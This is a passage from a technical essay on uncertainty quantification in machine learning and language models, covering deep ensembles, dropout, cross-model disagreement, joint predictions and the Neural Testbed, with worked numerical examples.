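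A model may also repeat the same wrong answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026), an ICML position paper, argues that most current uncertainty scores measure a model's self-consistency and so miss errors the model repeats. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) offers some evidence that information from outside the model helps detect these errors. Among the 5% of answers that varied least within a model, different models disagreed more about the wrong answers than about the right ones. The advantage of comparing models shrank where answers within a model varied more.

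Testing with coins and dice avoids the problem of estimating p*, because everyone knows the odds. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin, roll a die, pick a card and do seven other random tasks. They ran each prompt five times unchanged and five times with wording such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Each model answered "heads" in all ten coin flips and "4" in all ten die rolls.

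Five repetitions is a small sample, but Toney-Wails and Wails also recorded the predicted probabilities, which don't depend on sampling luck. GPT-4.1 gave heads a probability of 0.999 even for a coin described as fair. Its entropy was close to zero, but its error was about 2.8 nats, four times the error of a model that predicts 50/50 for someone who always picks A. For the fair die, it gave its chosen number a probability of 0.924 instead of 0.167. Specifying the odds sometimes made the predictions worse. When the prompt asked for a random card, DeepSeek-Chat's average probability for the card it picked rose from 0.6 to 0.994.

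All the answers were valid outcomes, so both models would have scored perfectly on a test of correctness. Toney-Wails and Wails also describe a study by Lovering and colleagues (2025) that stated the odds in word problems, such as a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles. Several model families still predicted probabilities that did not match those odds and changed with the wording of the prompt. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A model may also be able to state that a fair coin lands heads half the time but fail to act on it, in which case explaining the odds again would not help.

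### Looking for ambiguity directly

Since answers are a poor guide, some researchers have looked for ambiguity in the question instead. A common approach has a model write several clarified versions of a question, answer each one, and treat the differences among the answers as aleatoric uncertainty. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) shows that this method can underestimate or overestimate the ambiguity. A model that has learned only one reading may give the same answer to every version, while a model that is sensitive to wording may give different answers to two versions that mean the same thing.

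Two readings of a question can also have the same answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the highest occupied floor or to the tip, but the choice of measure could still matter for the user's next question.

Nahum and colleagues therefore leave out the answers. Their method generates clarifications, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups, much as semantic entropy does for answers. For a question about when the series *The Office* ended, one group might refer to the British version and another to the American. On three datasets, the method detected ambiguous inputs with an average score of 63.34, compared with 60.85 for methods that use answers, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. This gain is small, and the method still misses a great deal of ambiguity, but it produced between 4 and 26 times less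 text.

It would not help with the fire triangle, since that question has one reading and three right answers. Nahum and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases. It would not help an imitator of the doctors either, because nothing in the patient's record is ambiguous.

Detecting ambiguity may still be useful alongside other scores. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that even a combination of uncertainty scores does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and that a classifier for ambiguous questions adds information about which answers are likely to be wrong. These findings are consistent with Proposition 3.3, which rules out only scores computed from the model's prediction alone.

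### Varied behaviour is harder to learn

Ignorance and variation may tend to occur together. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) argue in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that the more widely a true distribution is spread, the harder it is for a network to learn. They analyse the last layer of a language model in a simplified setting where each context has k equally likely next tokens. The number of contexts the layer can store is proportional to its number of parameters divided by k, so contexts with ten possible continuations take about ten times the capacity of contexts with one.

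Training is slower too. Late in training, after time t and with a vocabulary of d tokens, the remaining error is roughly:

error ≈ k(d − k) / (t × d)

When the vocabulary is large, this is close to k/t, so ten continuations leave about ten times as much error as one. The formula assumes that the network trains on the true probabilities, but in practice it trains on one sampled response at a time. A demonstrator who always picks A pushes the network in the same direction every time, while one who chooses randomly between A and B pushes it towards A on some steps and B on others. This variation adds further error that more training at a fixed step size does not remove.

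To test the theory, Zucchet and colleagues trained a small language model on artificial text in which the two preceding words fix the probabilities of the next one, so they knew p* exactly. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the error was larger where more words could follow. Training on the true probabilities instead of samples reduced the error in these contexts but made almost no difference where only one word could follow. They found the same pattern in OLMo-2 1B, a published model with 1 billion parameters, when they used the 13-billion-parameter version to approximate the true distribution. That evidence is weaker, as they acknowledge, because the larger model is far from the true distribution of natural text.

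An imitator with equal amounts of data on two tasks has therefore probably learned less about the one where its demonstrator varies more. High entropy is thus some reason to suspect error, but it doesn't show the error's size or direction. On the artificial text, the network assigned some probability to words that could never follow, so its predictions had too much entropy, whereas those of the instruct models that Tomov and colleagues tested had too little.

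## Disagreement among models as a measure of ignorance

Sampling one model repeatedly shows only the spread of its own prediction. Training several models on the same demonstrator and comparing them also shows how much the prediction depends on chance differences in training.

Developers usually measure disagreement with a deep ensemble, a method Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). The developer trains the same architecture on the same data several times, each time with different random starting parameters and the data in a different order. For a new input, the developer averages the networks' predictions and calculates the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network. If the networks predict a quantity, each gives a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is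 the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of the means is the epistemic estimate. For example, if two networks predict that a person will spend 10 and 14 minutes on a task, each with a variance of 9, the aleatoric part is 9 and the epistemic part is 4.

Training takes a lot of compute, so most ensembles have only five to ten members. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but adds that their advantage shrinks once the individual members are well calibrated.

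Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step, and developers normally disable it after training. In the Monte Carlo version they leave it on, run the same input through the network perhaps 50 times, and treat the predictions as if they came from an ensemble of 50 networks. Gal and Ghahramani showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) that this approximates Bayesian inference in a model called a deep Gaussian process. The approximation can be poor. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a finding by Smith and Gal that dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty and can give confident predictions for inputs far from any training data.

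### Why members should differ where data are scarce

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 choices that a person made in the same situation, and 700 of them were A. An ensemble member that predicted A with 60% probability instead of 70% would have an extra loss of 0.022 nats per choice, or about 22 nats in total, so training pushes every member towards 70%. The members then agree, even though the person's choices vary. In a situation that the data don't cover, training doesn't directly penalise any prediction. Each member extrapolates from what it learned elsewhere, and members with different starting parameters may extrapolate differently.

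This argument makes three assumptions, and training the members from different random seeds does not guarantee any of them. The members must be diverse enough to disagree wherever the data allow different predictions. Their predictions must also represent the plausible models in roughly the right proportions, or the amount of disagreement is a poor measure of ignorance. At least one member must be close to the truth, since otherwise they may all agree on the same wrong prediction.

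### Objections to mutual information

Even if the members are a fair sample of the plausible models, mutual information may be the wrong summary of their differences. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, by Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, lists properties that a measure of ignorance should have and shows that mutual information lacks several of them. The table gives four sets of predictions for option A, with the entropies in nats.

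| Predicted probabilities of A | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) | Variance of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.083 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 and 1 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.010 |

The first two rows are the coin learners that Kirchhof and colleagues compared. Wimmer and colleagues argue that the first learner should score higher because it is more ignorant. They also expect the measure to stay the same when all the predictions shift by the same amount. The members' predictions are 20 percentage points apart in both of the last two rows, but the mutual information is almost four times as high in the last row.

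Adding the two parts together raises another objection. A learner that has seen no data should have the highest possible total uncertainty, and all of it should be epistemic. If total and epistemic uncertainty have the same maximum, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the person is unpredictable. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that total minus epistemic uncertainty can at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. The average entropy is not even a lower bound, since in the first row it is 0.5 nats, but the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.693.

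Their claim that mutual information can fail to rise when the predictions spread out around an unchanged average appears to be mistaken. In their example, the average changes. When it stays fixed, so does the entropy of the average prediction, and the members' average entropy can only fall because entropy is concave. Mutual information therefore cannot go down.

The other objections matter less to an imitator than to someone who wants a general measure of ignorance. An imitator predicting the next choice gains more from learning whether someone picks A 80% or 100% of the time than from learning whether they pick it 40% or 60% of the time, so the last two rows should differ.

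Among the alternatives, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) replaces entropy with variance, calculated separately for each possible response:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

Here p is one member's probability for the response and p̄ is the average over members. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this split on the grounds that it avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found. The split does treat the last two rows alike, but the variance when members are spread evenly is still only a third of the variance when they are divided between 0 and 1. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives both parts from the developer's chosen loss function, so the choice of measure depends on the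 task. Wimmer and colleagues also suggest replacing the weighted posterior with a set of plausible distributions, because a uniform distribution cannot distinguish a learner that knows nothing from one that knows all the odds are equally common.

### Do the two estimates differ in practice?

The high correlations that Kirchhof and colleagues cite come from the first large benchmark on this question, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024). They reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on two sets of labelled photographs, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Twelve methods produce a distribution over predictions, which a formula can split into two parts. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve, where 1 means both parts put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them.

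Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in the ImageNet training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) attributes some of the rest to the formula itself. For example, when all members confidently predict the same label, both parts must be close to zero.

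No method did best on every ImageNet task:

| Task | Methods that did best | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Detect corrupted images | Mahalanobis (distance from the training images in the network's internal representation) | Tuned on the same kind and severity of corruption; its lead vanished at the next severity |
| Predict how much human labellers disagree | Almost all about equal, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 | Mahalanobis had no correlation |
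| Predict which answers are wrong | Evidential networks, which output a distribution over probabilities directly | Their classifications were less accurate |
| Give calibrated probabilities | Temperature scaling (rescaling the outputs) and a Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the trained parameters) | Both used extra validation data |

Mucsányi and colleagues see more promise in using a separate method for each kind of uncertainty. When they paired the Mahalanobis distance with the entropy of an ordinary network, the correlation between the two estimates fell to 0.15. But a network can still predict well on an unfamiliar input, so the distance captures only part of its epistemic uncertainty.

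A high correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates doesn't prove that they have failed. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that good estimates of both should rise together if ambiguous inputs are harder to learn, so they changed one source of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment they trained on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should affect only the epistemic estimate. In the other they randomly swapped between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should mainly affect the aleatoric estimate. Their error score averages how far four correlations are from their ideal values. A perfect method would score 0, while one that reported total uncertainty as both estimates could score 0.5.

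Averaged over four datasets, deep ensembles scored 0.434 and Monte Carlo dropout 0.460 with the mutual-information formula (lower is better). The best method, which adds random noise to the network's weights, scored 0.363. An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet did better, at 0.248. Its epistemic estimate behaved almost ideally, with a correlation with classification error of about 0.97 when the amount of data changed and 0.015 when the label noise changed. Its aleatoric estimate failed, with a correlation of 0.947 when the amount of data changed, although it should have stayed constant.

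Wimmer and colleagues had already found that the aleatoric estimate depends on the amount of data. In their experiments it mostly fell as data were added, whereas de Jong and colleagues saw it rise on CIFAR-10. De Jong and colleagues trained for longer on small datasets to prevent underfitting, which may explain the difference. Their results are also averages over whole datasets, but an imitator has to decide for each input whether to ask.

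Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) checked estimates input by input in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the numbers to be predicted from known random processes, so they could calculate both uncertainties and compare them with the estimates of 17 methods. The rank correlations between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Two methods based on Gaussian processes performed best.

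The two estimates were less entangled than Mucsányi and colleagues had reported. Their correlation was 0.36 for deep ensembles and 0.50 for dropout, compared with 0.42 between the true noise and the true spread of plausible functions. But these were small tabular problems with numerical answers, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers or language models.

Wizgall and colleagues also separate epistemic uncertainty, measured by squared error, into two terms:

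epistemic uncertainty = spread of the plausible truths + (their average − the network's prediction)²

All 17 methods tracked the first term more closely than the sum. Suppose the plausible averages for the task that takes a person 10 to 14 minutes have a mean of 12 and a variance of 4, but every member of an ensemble predicts 20. The epistemic uncertainty is the variance plus the squared difference between the prediction and the mean, or 4 + (20 − 12)² = 68, but the ensemble's estimate is zero because its members all agree.

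### Comparing different language models

Training several large language models from scratch is rarely affordable, but many companies have published models of similar size. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues use these as an ensemble in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They took five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampled answers to ten kinds of task, including trivia, translation and summarising, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning:

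variation within the model = 1 − similarity of its answers to each other

disagreement across models = similarity of its answers to each other − their similarity to other models' answers

If a model's answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.40 to those of other models, the variation is 0.05 and the disagreement is 0.55. Hamidieh and colleagues call the variation aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement epistemic uncertainty, and add them to get a total of 0.60.

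Total uncertainty detects errors that a model repeats. With ten sampled answers in each case, it separated wrong answers from right ones better than variation within the model did. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, total uncertainty scored 0.733 on average and variation within the model scored 0.582, where 0.5 is chance. Drawing more samples from one model did not eliminate the difference. For Mistral 7B on trivia questions, 20 answers from the model itself gave a score of 0.76, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.87.

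Some of the other gains are based on very few errors. Hamidieh and colleagues used 100 questions per task, and the models answered 93% to 97% correctly on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. So Mistral's improvement there, from 0.458 to 0.819, depends on about five wrong answers.

Disagreement is a weaker signal when a question has many good answers. On TruthfulQA, which has open-ended questions, the average score rose only from 0.533 to 0.557. For summaries, disagreement alone scored 0.527, close to chance, because two good summaries can differ in meaning. Disagreement also misleads when the models have learned different things, since a correct model will disagree with incorrect ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of real search queries, including the other models lowered the score from 0.808 to 0.713.

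Adding epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together removes the distinction between them. The similarity among one model's answers cancels out, so the total is 1 minus the similarity across models. The total is useful for catching errors, but an imitator could not use it to decide whether to ask its demonstrator.

### When the models share training data

Disagreement measures how sensitive a prediction is to whatever differed between the ensemble's members. In a standard deep ensemble, only the random seeds differ, so an error in the data affects every member. Suppose the software that records a person's choices logs "A" whenever the person closes the window without choosing. All the members learn to predict A too often, and they agree. Training each member on a different random sample of the records would not help, because the error is in all the samples.

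Ensemble members become even more alike when they share part of their training. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) finds that diversity falls following a power law as members share a larger fraction of their training before they branch off. Shared training also limits ensembles of low-rank adapters, which are small add-ons to one trained model. De Jong and colleagues saw a similar effect in image classifiers. When they fine-tuned three members from the same pretrained network, the epistemic estimates were very small, and their correlation with label noise rose from 0.312 to 0.985. Shared pretraining cannot fully explain the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found. They also used pretrained networks on ImageNet, but the correlations were just as high on CIFAR-10, where they trained from scratch.

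Models from different companies differ in more ways than copies of one model with noise added to its weights, and Hamidieh and colleagues found that they gave larger gains. The researchers warn, however, that models trained on similar data can still share errors, in which case disagreement understates epistemic uncertainty. If a false claim is common on the web, all five models may repeat it.

Shared errors don't always come from shared gaps in knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) examines whether they come from shared seeds, shared prompts or a preference for certain answer letters. A model that favours the letter A in multiple-choice tests will appear to know the answer whenever it is A. Two models that favour different letters will disagree even if they know equally little. Developers can check for this by shuffling the options and seeing whether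 the models still disagree on the same questions.

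## Joint predictions as a test of what a network knows

To test whether an ensemble's members disagree by the right amount, researchers can score the ensemble's joint predictions against people's actual responses. A joint prediction assigns a probability to each combination of several responses.

Suppose a network gives "rabbit" and "duck" a probability of 0.5 each for the drawing that Osband and colleagues use. Now ask it which labels two randomly chosen people would give. Two very different joint predictions fit the same 50/50:

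| First label, second label | Ambiguous drawing | Too little data |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit, rabbit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Rabbit, duck | 0.25 | 0 |
| Duck, rabbit | 0.25 | 0 |
| Duck, duck | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In both columns, each person says "rabbit" half the time. If the first person says "rabbit", the probability that the second does too is the probability that both say it divided by the probability that the first does. For the ambiguous drawing this is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the first label doesn't change the prediction for the second. In the other column it is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the first label makes the second certain.

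An ordinary network outputs only marginal predictions, the probabilities for one response to one input. If it gives two possible responses 0.5 each, multiplying the marginals for two responses to the same input assigns 0.25 to every pair, whether the input is ambiguous or the network hasn't learned the answer. An ensemble can represent either case, because its joint prediction multiplies the probabilities within each member before averaging over the members. Two members at (0.5, 0.5) assign 0.25 to every pair, as expected for an ambiguous input. Members at (1, 0) and (0, 1) assign 0.5 to each pair of matching responses and 0 to the other pairs, as expected when the input has one correct answer that the network hasn't learned.

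### The link to de Finetti's theorem

A theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti explains why a joint prediction contains this information. Suppose the probability of a series of labels never depends on their order, however long the series is. Then the joint prediction must be a weighted average over possible distributions p, with the labels independent under each one:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over p of [p(y₁) × … × p(yₙ)]

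The weights represent beliefs about the true distribution p*, as in a posterior. A network that makes joint predictions of this kind therefore implicitly represents beliefs about p*, even without an explicit posterior over its parameters.

For two labels, the probability of two rabbits equals the square of the average p(rabbit) plus the variance of p(rabbit). That variance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the ambiguous drawing and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the other column. It is the epistemic part of the variance split for ensembles. Pairs of labels reveal only the variance, so distinguishing two sets of beliefs with the same variance requires longer series of labels.

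The condition about order matters when a network imitates people. Suppose half of all people say "rabbit", but each person remembers their first answer and repeats it. If both labels come from one person, they will always match, so even a network with a perfect model of the population should assign probability 0.5 to each matching pair. The test works as intended only if the labels come from separate people, or from occasions that don't influence each other.

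### Scoring ten labels together

The joint log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a joint prediction gave to the labels observed. Consider three predictors, each of which gives the first label a 50/50 chance:

- The independent predictor treats every label as a fresh coin flip.
- The constant predictor assumes that everyone gives the same label, but doesn't know which.
- The uniform predictor considers every possible share of rabbits equally likely.

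Ten people label the drawing, and the table gives the joint log-loss in nats for three possible outcomes.

| Predictor | Ten the same | Nine the same, one different | Five of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Constant | 0.69 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Uniform | 2.40 | 4.70 | 7.93 |

The independent predictor gives every series a probability of 1/2¹⁰, so its log loss is always 10 ln 2. The constant predictor gives a series of ten rabbits a probability of 1/2, for a log loss of only ln 2, but it gives zero probability to any series with a single duck among the rabbits.

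The uniform predictor updates its probabilities after each label. After k rabbits and no ducks, it gives another rabbit a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2), so its probabilities for ten rabbits in a row are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11. Their product is 1/11, which is a log loss of ln 11, or about 2.40 nats. The probability of a mixed series is 1/11 divided by the number of possible orders of its labels. Five rabbits and five ducks can come in 252 orders, so each order has a probability of 1/2,772. If people are evenly split, the uniform predictor's total log loss over ten labels is on average about 0.52 nats higher than the independent predictor's.

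All three predictors have a log-loss of 0.693 nats on the first label, so marginal log-loss can't distinguish them there. The joint loss distinguishes them because it also depends on how well each predictor uses the earlier labels to predict the later ones.

### From predictions to decisions

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives a practical reason to care about the difference between marginal and joint predictions. A service chooses two films to recommend to a user who is equally likely to be one of two types. One film appeals only to the first type and another only to the second, so each has a 50% chance of pleasing the user. Two safer films have a 62% chance each. Marginal predictions favour the safer pair, but the user dislikes both of those films more than 10% of the time, while the first pair almost always includes a film the user likes. Only a joint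 prediction shows this, because the advantage depends on the user liking one film exactly when they dislike the other.

Osband and colleagues turn this kind of failure into a theorem: the lowest possible marginal log-loss can accompany decisions no better than chance. In their construction, someone guesses an even number n of labels for a single input, and earns most by getting exactly half of them right:

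reward = 1 − (share right − share wrong)²

All n labels are actually the same, and "rabbit" and "duck" are equally likely. Guessing "rabbit" for half of them and "duck" for the other half therefore guarantees a reward of 1. The independent predictor has perfect marginal predictions, but under its predictions every list of guesses has the same expected reward, 1 − 1/n. It therefore picks a list at random, which earns 1 − 1/n on average. That is 0.5 with two labels and 0.9 with ten. The theorem thus shows that marginal predictions can be useless for a decision, but not that the loss of reward is always large.

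A second theorem, which Wen and colleagues prove, is more encouraging:

expected reward ≥ best achievable reward − √(2 × KL)

The KL divergence here compares the network's joint prediction with the ideal one, which an exact posterior would give from the same training data. The theorem holds for any distribution of data, but it assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the action and the labels in the joint prediction. It also assumes that the decision-maker picks the action with the highest predicted reward. A divergence of 0.005 nats guarantees a reward within 0.1 of the best achievable. At 0.5 nats the theorem guarantees only a reward within 1 of the best, which is already true of any reward between 0 and 1.

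Osband and colleagues informally state this result as small joint log-loss leading to near-optimal decisions. More precisely, the loss has to be close to the ideal predictor's, which may be large. If people are evenly split over the drawing, for example, the ideal loss on ten labels is 6.93 nats. Wen and colleagues point out that one can estimate the joint log-loss from test data, but not its distance from the ideal, because that requires the exact posterior. A developer can therefore rank networks by joint loss without learning how close the best one is to the ideal.

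Repeated decisions show more directly what an imitator could gain from joint predictions. Wen and colleagues consider K slot machines, of which all but one are known to pay out half the time. The other machine pays out either always or never, with equal probability. The marginal prediction for every machine is 50/50, but the best plan is to try that machine first. Someone with only marginal predictions can't pick it out and needs on the order of K tries to find it. An imitator faces the same problem if it predicts 50/50 on many inputs and the demonstrator's answer would be informative on only one of them.

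They also prove a general guarantee for such problems, but it is weak for short joint predictions. The average shortfall per choice can include a term of K/√(2n), where n is the number of outcomes predicted for each machine. With ten machines (K = 10), n has to reach 5,000 before this term falls to 0.1.

An imitator that learns from answers one at a time needs more than marginal predictions, even if it never chooses its questions. The imitator that weighed "always A", "always B" and "picks at random" predicted 50/50 before any response and again after seeing one A and one B. If the next response is A, its probability of A should rise to 0.83 in the first case and stay at 0.5 in the second. The 50/50 prediction alone doesn't determine which update is right, so the imitator must store more than that. Wen and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner that updates step by step can stay within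 ε nats of the ideal total loss only if it retains all but ε nats of the information its data provide about the later responses jointly.

### Why random test inputs reveal little

The labels so far have all been for one drawing, but real test sets contain many different inputs. Scoring the joint prediction for the labels of ten inputs chosen at random fails as a test of what a network knows. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) explains why, using a bag of coins that each have their own unknown bias, with any bias equally likely. With 1,000 coins in the bag, ten random draws include a repeat only about 4% of the time. Without a repeat, earlier tosses don't help predict later ones, so the independent predictor is exactly right. On average, its joint loss exceeds the ideal by only about 0.0025 nats out of 6.93.

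Inputs with many features cause the same problem, because you can rarely learn much about one random photograph from another. Osband and colleagues checked this with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. They compared the ideal predictor with one that always predicts 50/50. With five or more features, the two losses differed by less than a factor of two, even on batches of 10,000 random inputs.

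Repeating a single input ten times would restore the difference, but it would not expose another kind of bad predictor, one that ignores which coin is tossed and assumes that all coins share a single unknown bias. This predictor is perfect on ten tosses of one coin, but given tosses of two coins, it would treat heads on one as evidence for heads on the other.

Osband and colleagues therefore propose dyadic sampling. They draw two inputs at random, then fill a batch of ten by repeatedly picking one of the two. Suppose a batch has five tosses of each coin, and one coin always lands heads while the other always lands tails. The ideal predictor learns about each coin separately and has a loss of 3.58 nats. The independent predictor's loss is 6.93, and the loss of the one that assumes a shared bias is 7.93. The shared-bias predictor would have the lowest loss if both coins always landed heads,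 but its average loss over the bag is higher than the ideal predictor's. In the logistic regression tests, dyadic batches of ten picked out the ideal predictor at every input size tried.

Dyadic sampling is a heuristic, as Osband and colleagues acknowledge, and someone could design a predictor that does well on pairs of inputs and badly on larger sets. They argue that this is unlikely to matter for most problems, because a predictor that relates every pair of inputs correctly will usually handle three as well. They give a mathematical argument for Gaussian processes, which are fully determined by their means and pairwise covariances.

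Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, had met the same difficulty in models that predict quantities. They found that marginal scores almost entirely determined the joint scores of random batches, and concluded that joint likelihood was a poor test. Wen and colleagues objected that a low joint loss guarantees good decisions, while a low marginal loss does not. The two positions are compatible because the guarantee concerns the exact value of the joint loss, whereas Wang and colleagues were concerned that the part not determined by marginal scores is too small to see on random batches, as the bag of coins confirms.

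Their own solution is to replace each model's marginal predictions with those of a reference model, so that only the predicted correlations between inputs can affect the score. They also choose inputs for which the reference model predicts strong correlations. On eight standard datasets, dropout ranked last of seven methods on average, even though its marginal scores were good. Deep ensembles ranked second, close behind a sampling method that requires much more computation.

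Correlations also help in choosing questions. An imitator that has to predict the response to one particular input should ask about inputs whose answers would change that prediction. Wang and colleagues tested this by letting models choose training examples to improve predictions at known test points. On artificial data, models with more accurate correlations chose better examples, with a correlation of 0.762 between the two.

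### The Neural Testbed

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) compare methods on artificial data, so that p* is known. They give a small network random weights and treat its outputs as the true probabilities of two labels. They use this network to generate between 1 and 1,000 training examples, each with two features, and train every method on them. Then they measure the KL divergence of each method's predictions from the true probabilities, for single labels and for ten at once. With only two features, random inputs are close enough together to be informative, so the original testbed doesn't need dyadic sampling.

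| Method | Marginal divergence | Joint divergence, ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop (a bell curve for each weight) | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel (one network generates the weights of many) | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient MCMC (samples networks using noisy training steps) | 0.122 | 0.947 |

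The marginal results are nearly identical, but the joint results differ by up to 45%. A single network treats labels as independent, so its joint divergence should be about ten times its marginal divergence, and it roughly is. Deep ensembles and dropout do barely better than a single network, so the disagreement among their members does little to help predict several labels together.

Adding prior functions to an ensemble helps considerably, most of all when data are scarce. Each member gets its own fixed random network, whose output is added to the member's own. Training compensates for this random output where there are data. Elsewhere, the random outputs make the members' predictions differ, which supplies some of the diversity that ordinary ensembles lack. Stochastic gradient MCMC does best, but needs orders of magnitude more computation even on these tiny problems.

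Wen and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover these divergences, because they measure distance from the truth rather than from the ideal posterior. The evidence that they matter for decisions is experimental. Osband and colleagues gave the methods, except the computationally demanding MCMC, a choice of 1,000 actions with 50 features each. At every step, each method sampled one plausible network and took the action that network rated highest. Over 50,000 steps, methods with lower joint divergence lost much less reward, while marginal divergence did not correlate significantly with lost reward. The ranking of methods by joint divergence was also stable when Osband and colleagues changed the width or activation function of the network that generated the data.

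The later experiments with dyadic sampling extend this to 100 features. Random batches no longer distinguished the methods, and the advantage of prior functions seemed to vanish, but it returned with dyadic batches. On ten real datasets, including handwritten digits and small photographs, the methods again had similar marginal losses but very different joint losses. Their joint losses on these datasets had a correlation of 0.94 with those on the artificial data.

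The real datasets, however, are weaker evidence for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Each test image has one recorded label, so every copy of it in a dyadic batch gets that label. Suppose people are evenly split over a drawing, the recorded label is "rabbit", and the drawing fills five places in a batch. A network that correctly predicts an even split, independently for each copy, loses 5 ln 2, or 3.47 nats, while the constant predictor loses 0.69. The correct prediction therefore scores worse than one that treats all the uncertainty as epistemic. Osband and colleagues reply, in effect, that identical images in image benchmarks almost always get the same label. That may be a fair approximation for photographs of digits, but it is a poor one for a demonstrator who varies on purpose. The artificial data don't have this problem, because every copy gets a new label drawn from the true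 probabilities.

A predictor can also do well on exact copies just by recognising that they are copies. Osband and colleagues ran tests on ImageNet that included the epinet, a small network added to an existing one. They randomly cropped and flipped each copy and got similar results. Cropping makes the copies harder to recognise, but they all still share a single recorded label.

### Joint loss on a single input

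Even if the test set has separate labels for each copy, a low joint loss shows only that a network distinguishes ignorance from variation well on average. The network can still be badly wrong about a particular input. If it treats one drawing as ambiguous when everyone would call it a rabbit, its joint loss on ten labels is 6.93 nats, compared with 0.69 for the constant predictor. Averaged over 1,000 test inputs, that difference adds only 0.006 nats to the loss.

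Collecting more labels for the same input helps to establish p*. Ten "rabbit" labels are not conclusive, since a population in which 90% say "rabbit" produces ten in a row 35% of the time, but a hundred would be much stronger evidence. Even knowing p* doesn't settle how uncertain the network should have been before it saw those labels. A network that was certain of "rabbit" would have zero loss on the ten labels even if it had been guessing. Checking whether it was guessing requires other drawings on which it was equally certain. If half of those turn out to be ducks, its loss on them is infinite, and the constant predictor's uncertainty was justified. A claim to know the answer for one input can therefore be tested only on a group of similar inputs, and an imitator that relies on such a test has to assume that its next input belongs to the group.

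Most of these results come from small classifiers, and Osband and colleagues left language modelling out of their ten datasets because it usually requires a different type of network. The argument has reached research on language models, where *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) cites both Wen and colleagues and a method for fine-tuning language models as epistemic neural networks. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, recalibrating 45 published model checkpoints, from families such as Pythia and Qwen, lowered their log-loss on new text by less than 0.34%. Checking marginal calibration therefore reveals little room for improvement, even though a calibrated model may still have a lot to learn.

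In one sense, language models already make joint predictions, because the probability they assign to a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. But running the rabbit-or-duck test on a language model would require several people's independent continuations of the same passage, and a long passage usually appears in the data with only one.

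## Epistemic neural networks and the epinet

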